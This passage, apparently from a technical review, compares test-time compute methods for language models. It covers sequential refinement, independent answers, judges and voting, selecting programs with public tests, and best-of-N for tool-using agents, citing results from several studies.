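| Zeng and colleagues | Reasoning models, 1.5B to 32B | "Wait" or "Alternatively" after a finished solution | The last | 40 continuations |
| Sharma and Chopra | Mostly instruction-tuned models | New attempts that build on earlier ones | A vote over the attempts | Up to 4,096 tokens per attempt |

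The limit of 4,096 tokens may explain much of the disagreement. Zeng and colleagues found that limits below 16,000 tokens significantly hurt their reasoning models on AIME. A model that runs out of tokens fails in every independent attempt, while a sequential attempt can continue the unfinished work. This would explain why the largest leads are on AIME, and why Qwen3-235B gained nothing from more independent answers on AIME 2024, scoring 43.3% with three and 40.0% with nine. If so, the comparison mostly shows that a model needs enough tokens to finish its answer.

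How the final answer is chosen also matters. Sharma and Chopra vote over all the attempts, while the other two studies submit the last answer. That leaves them without the protection that Snell and colleagues' revision chains needed against a later revision replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

The type of model probably matters too. In Wu's experiment, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer to 30% of the problems after the first "Wait", and its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 18.9% after the second. A model that does little checking by itself has more to gain from being prompted to recheck its answer. But this cannot fully explain the results, since both GPT-OSS models are built for reasoning and also did better with sequential attempts.

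Some of the reported leads for sequential refinement are also less certain than they look. Sharma and Chopra report that GPT-OSS-20B, given six attempts on AIME 2025, scores 60.0% with sequential refinement and 46.7% with independent answers. But in their separate comparison of seven voting rules, the same sequential configuration scores 46.7% to 50.0%, which removes most of the lead. They also matched the methods on the maximum number of tokens the attempts could generate, which leaves out the compute used to reread earlier attempts.

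A test could settle this if it gave the same reasoning models up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, used the same voting method for sequential and independent attempts, and counted the tokens the models reread. Until someone runs that test, independent answers are the better choice for a reasoning model that has enough tokens to finish. A sequential method is worth testing when attempts are short or when the model was not trained to think at length.

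Rance and colleagues estimate that sequential methods would gain at least 5.8 points of accuracy if runs no longer got stuck on wrong answers. Mixing models increased coverage most when the strongest model made about 83% of the calls and two weaker ones shared the rest. To turn this coverage into final accuracy, they explored with the mixture and gradually shifted to the strongest model alone. Combined with repeated pooling of answers, this scored 2.2 points higher on olympiad mathematics and 2.3 points higher on reasoning games than GPT-OSS-120B alone, at lower cost. They did not test frontier models.

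### A comparison that charges every call

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest test of these choices on recent reasoning models. In October 2026, they reported results for five low-cost models on 350 tasks: 60 in competition mathematics, 100 in competitive programming, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 command-line tasks. They fixed the test set before running any evaluations and counted the dollar cost of every call, including calls for selection and critique.

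Each model first answered once, with up to 131,072 tokens for mathematics and code. The other methods could use two or four times that limit:

- **Two answers.** The first answer wins ties in mathematics. In programming, the program that passes more of the task's public examples wins.
- **Three answers and a judge.** The same model reads its three answers and picks one.
- **Self-revision.** The model critiques its answer and then revises it, unless the critique finds nothing wrong.

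On workflows and command-line tasks, the first two methods compare plans and carry out only one. With self-revision, the model reviews its work after every two turns on these tasks. The table shows the average change relative to answering once, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Domain | Two answers | Three answers and a judge | Self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 (−0.7 to +2.0) | +4.0 (+0.3 to +7.7) | +0.8 (−1.7 to +3.3) |
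| Code | +6.2 (+4.2 to +8.2) | −8.6 (−11.8 to −5.4) | −0.5 (−1.5 to 0.0) |
| Workflows | −4.2 (−7.2 to −1.4) | −4.6 (−7.4 to −1.9) | −7.2 (−11.2 to −3.4) |
| Command line | 0.0 (−5.6 to +5.6) | 0.0 (−4.4 to +4.4) | −5.0 (−10.0 to 0.0) |

Only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B had room in their context windows for self-revision. The mathematics result rests on three changes in 120 pairs of answers. Flash corrected one wrong answer and recovered one empty submission, while Qwen3-Next made one correct answer wrong. Three changes are too few to show a benefit or a harm, but the result suggests that one round of critique rarely changes what a modern reasoning model submits.

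Using three answers and a judge worked better in mathematics. Flash rose from 46 correct problems to 52, though that gain is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Qwen3-Next found a correct answer to 38 problems but submitted a correct one for only 30, one fewer than with a single answer. Across all five models, a plain vote over the same three answers gave 182 correct submissions out of 292, nearly as many as the judge's 186 when a failed judgement kept an existing answer. Voting also cost 12% to 21% less because it is free once the answers exist, so a judge is worth adding only if the improvement justifies the extra cost.

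A stronger model at full price still beat Flash's best result and cost less. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of the 60 mathematics problems with one answer each, at 10.3 cents per problem. Flash with a judge solved 52 at 17.6 cents per problem.

Yang and colleagues did not test a trained PRM or step-level search, so their results do not rule out gains from either. They also ran each model only once on each task with each method, so small differences between individual models are uncertain.

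### Code and executable tests

When writing code, the system can run tests on a candidate program before submitting it. The tests act as a verifier that uses no model tokens, and their results don't depend on how convincing the program looks. They can also show the model which input failed, which gives it more information for a revision than a critique based on the program alone.

The loss of 8.6 points with a judge came mostly from failed judgements, not from bad programs. GLM-5, another of the five models, wrote at least one correct program for 88 of the 100 tasks but submitted only 55. In 27 of the 33 lost tasks, the judge returned no valid choice. Yang and colleagues then applied other selection rules to the same saved programs, without generating anything new:

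| Selection rule | Correct submissions out of 500, five models | Change from one answer, in points | GLM-5, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 376 | −8.6 | 55 |
| Judge, or the first available program if it fails | 437 | +3.6 | 78 |
| Most public examples passed | 453 | +6.8 | 87 |

The fallback takes no extra compute and turns a large loss into a gain. Any system that adds a selection stage should keep a finished answer to use if that stage fails.

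Selecting programs with public examples gave a correct submission for 453 of the 457 sets that contained a correct program, and omitting the judge saved 12% to 49% of the cost. This method does better partly because it always returns a program, but it also selects more accurately. In the 98 sets that mixed correct and wrong programs, it selected a correct one 94 times, compared with 78 for the judge with the fallback. Using the judge to break ties gave 452 correct submissions, one fewer than taking the earliest tied program.

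Sampling two programs already gained 6.2 points, so a third added little. Sampling a second program and running the examples is therefore a good first use of extra compute. It adds nothing for a model like Flash, which solved 99 of the 100 tasks with one attempt. In each single attempt, the model could run its program on the examples before submitting, so it could already use the results to revise. One further round of revision changed only one submission in 200, when a critique ran out of space and Flash submitted nothing.

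S* (2025) combines parallel sampling with refinement. With a 32B reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, this method did 9.9% better than majority voting over 16 programs and 15.6% better than a chain of revisions guided by public tests. The second comparison is hard to interpret because the chain started from one program and had only two rounds of debugging, and GPT-4o mini, a weaker model without long reasoning, wrote the revisions.

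A wrong program can also pass every test, which is the weakness Stroebl and colleagues measured. Running the public examples is the best way to choose among candidate programs when those examples are good, as they are in this programming benchmark. If there are only a few weak examples, improving the tests helps more than generating more candidates.

### Agents that change their environment

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a command line or an app's interface. Suppose an agent is asked to pay a friend back for dinner and sends the money to the wrong person. Discarding the attempt does not undo the payment, and a second attempt starts with less money in the account. Best-of-N works only if the system can reset the environment, run each attempt in a separate copy, or restrict the attempts to actions that change nothing.

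This is why Yang and colleagues had the agents compare plans before acting. The averages mostly measure whether the models could follow that format. On workflows, the planning or selection stage failed on 117 of 160 tasks for GPT-OSS-120B and on 159 for MiniMax M2.5. The number of tasks Flash solved rose from 78 to 82 with two plans and to 81 with four. These results don't show whether comparing plans helps when both stages work reliably.

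With a review after every two turns during the task, Flash solved 55 workflows instead of 78, a drop that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The average loss of 7.2 points comes entirely from Flash, because Qwen3-Next solved no workflows with or without reviews. The reviews also raised Flash's cost per workflow from 2.0 to 3.0 cents.

Revising less often may do less damage. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) tested when an agent should reflect, using GPT-4.1 on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that mainly involves searching the web and reading files. A second model scored each step, and the agent reflected only if the score fell below a threshold.

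| When the agent reflects | Tasks solved, out of 165 |
|---|---|
| Never | 92 |
| After every step | 91 |
| After steps scored below 8 | 88 |
| After steps scored below 5 | 86 |
| After steps scored below 2 | 93 |

The team concludes that the benefit of reflection depends mainly on knowing when to use it. This fits the finding that frequent reflection harmed Flash's workflows, but the best setting solved only one more task than no reflection. The results also don't follow a steady trend, since reflecting after every step did better than reflecting after steps scored below 5. It is safer to conclude that frequent reflection does not help this agent and that a threshold needs testing before use.

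Running whole attempts in parallel helped much more. Best-of-4 solved 104 of the same tasks, compared with 94 for beam search and 92 for diverse verifier tree search, which equalled the single-attempt baseline. The OPPO team attributes the weak search results to a verifier too inaccurate to guide the agent step by step. GAIA suits best-of-N because searching the web and reading a file leave little to undo.

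The selection method determined how much of that gain the agent kept. Accuracy was 63.0% when a model compared all four results side by side, 59.4% when it scored each result separately, and 56.8% with a vote, only a point above the baseline. Using four different models for the four attempts also raised coverage from 69.1% to 74.5%, although each of the other three models was weaker than GPT-4.1 on its own.

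Sometimes an agent fails because it lacks instructions that more attempts won't supply. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.5 improve a written guide to a type of task by studying its own successes and failures. The best guide raised its score on a spreadsheet benchmark from 50.2% to 85.8%. Repeated independent attempts without the guide scored 31 points lower than that, even though a task counted as solved if any attempt was correct. On a question-answering benchmark, where the guide added only 2.3 points, independent attempts came within 0.4 points of the guide's score under the same rule. Sequential refinement, scored on its final response, matched neither gain. When an agent keeps failing in the same way across many tasks, it is better to use part of the compute budget to fix its instructions once than to use it all on retrying every task.
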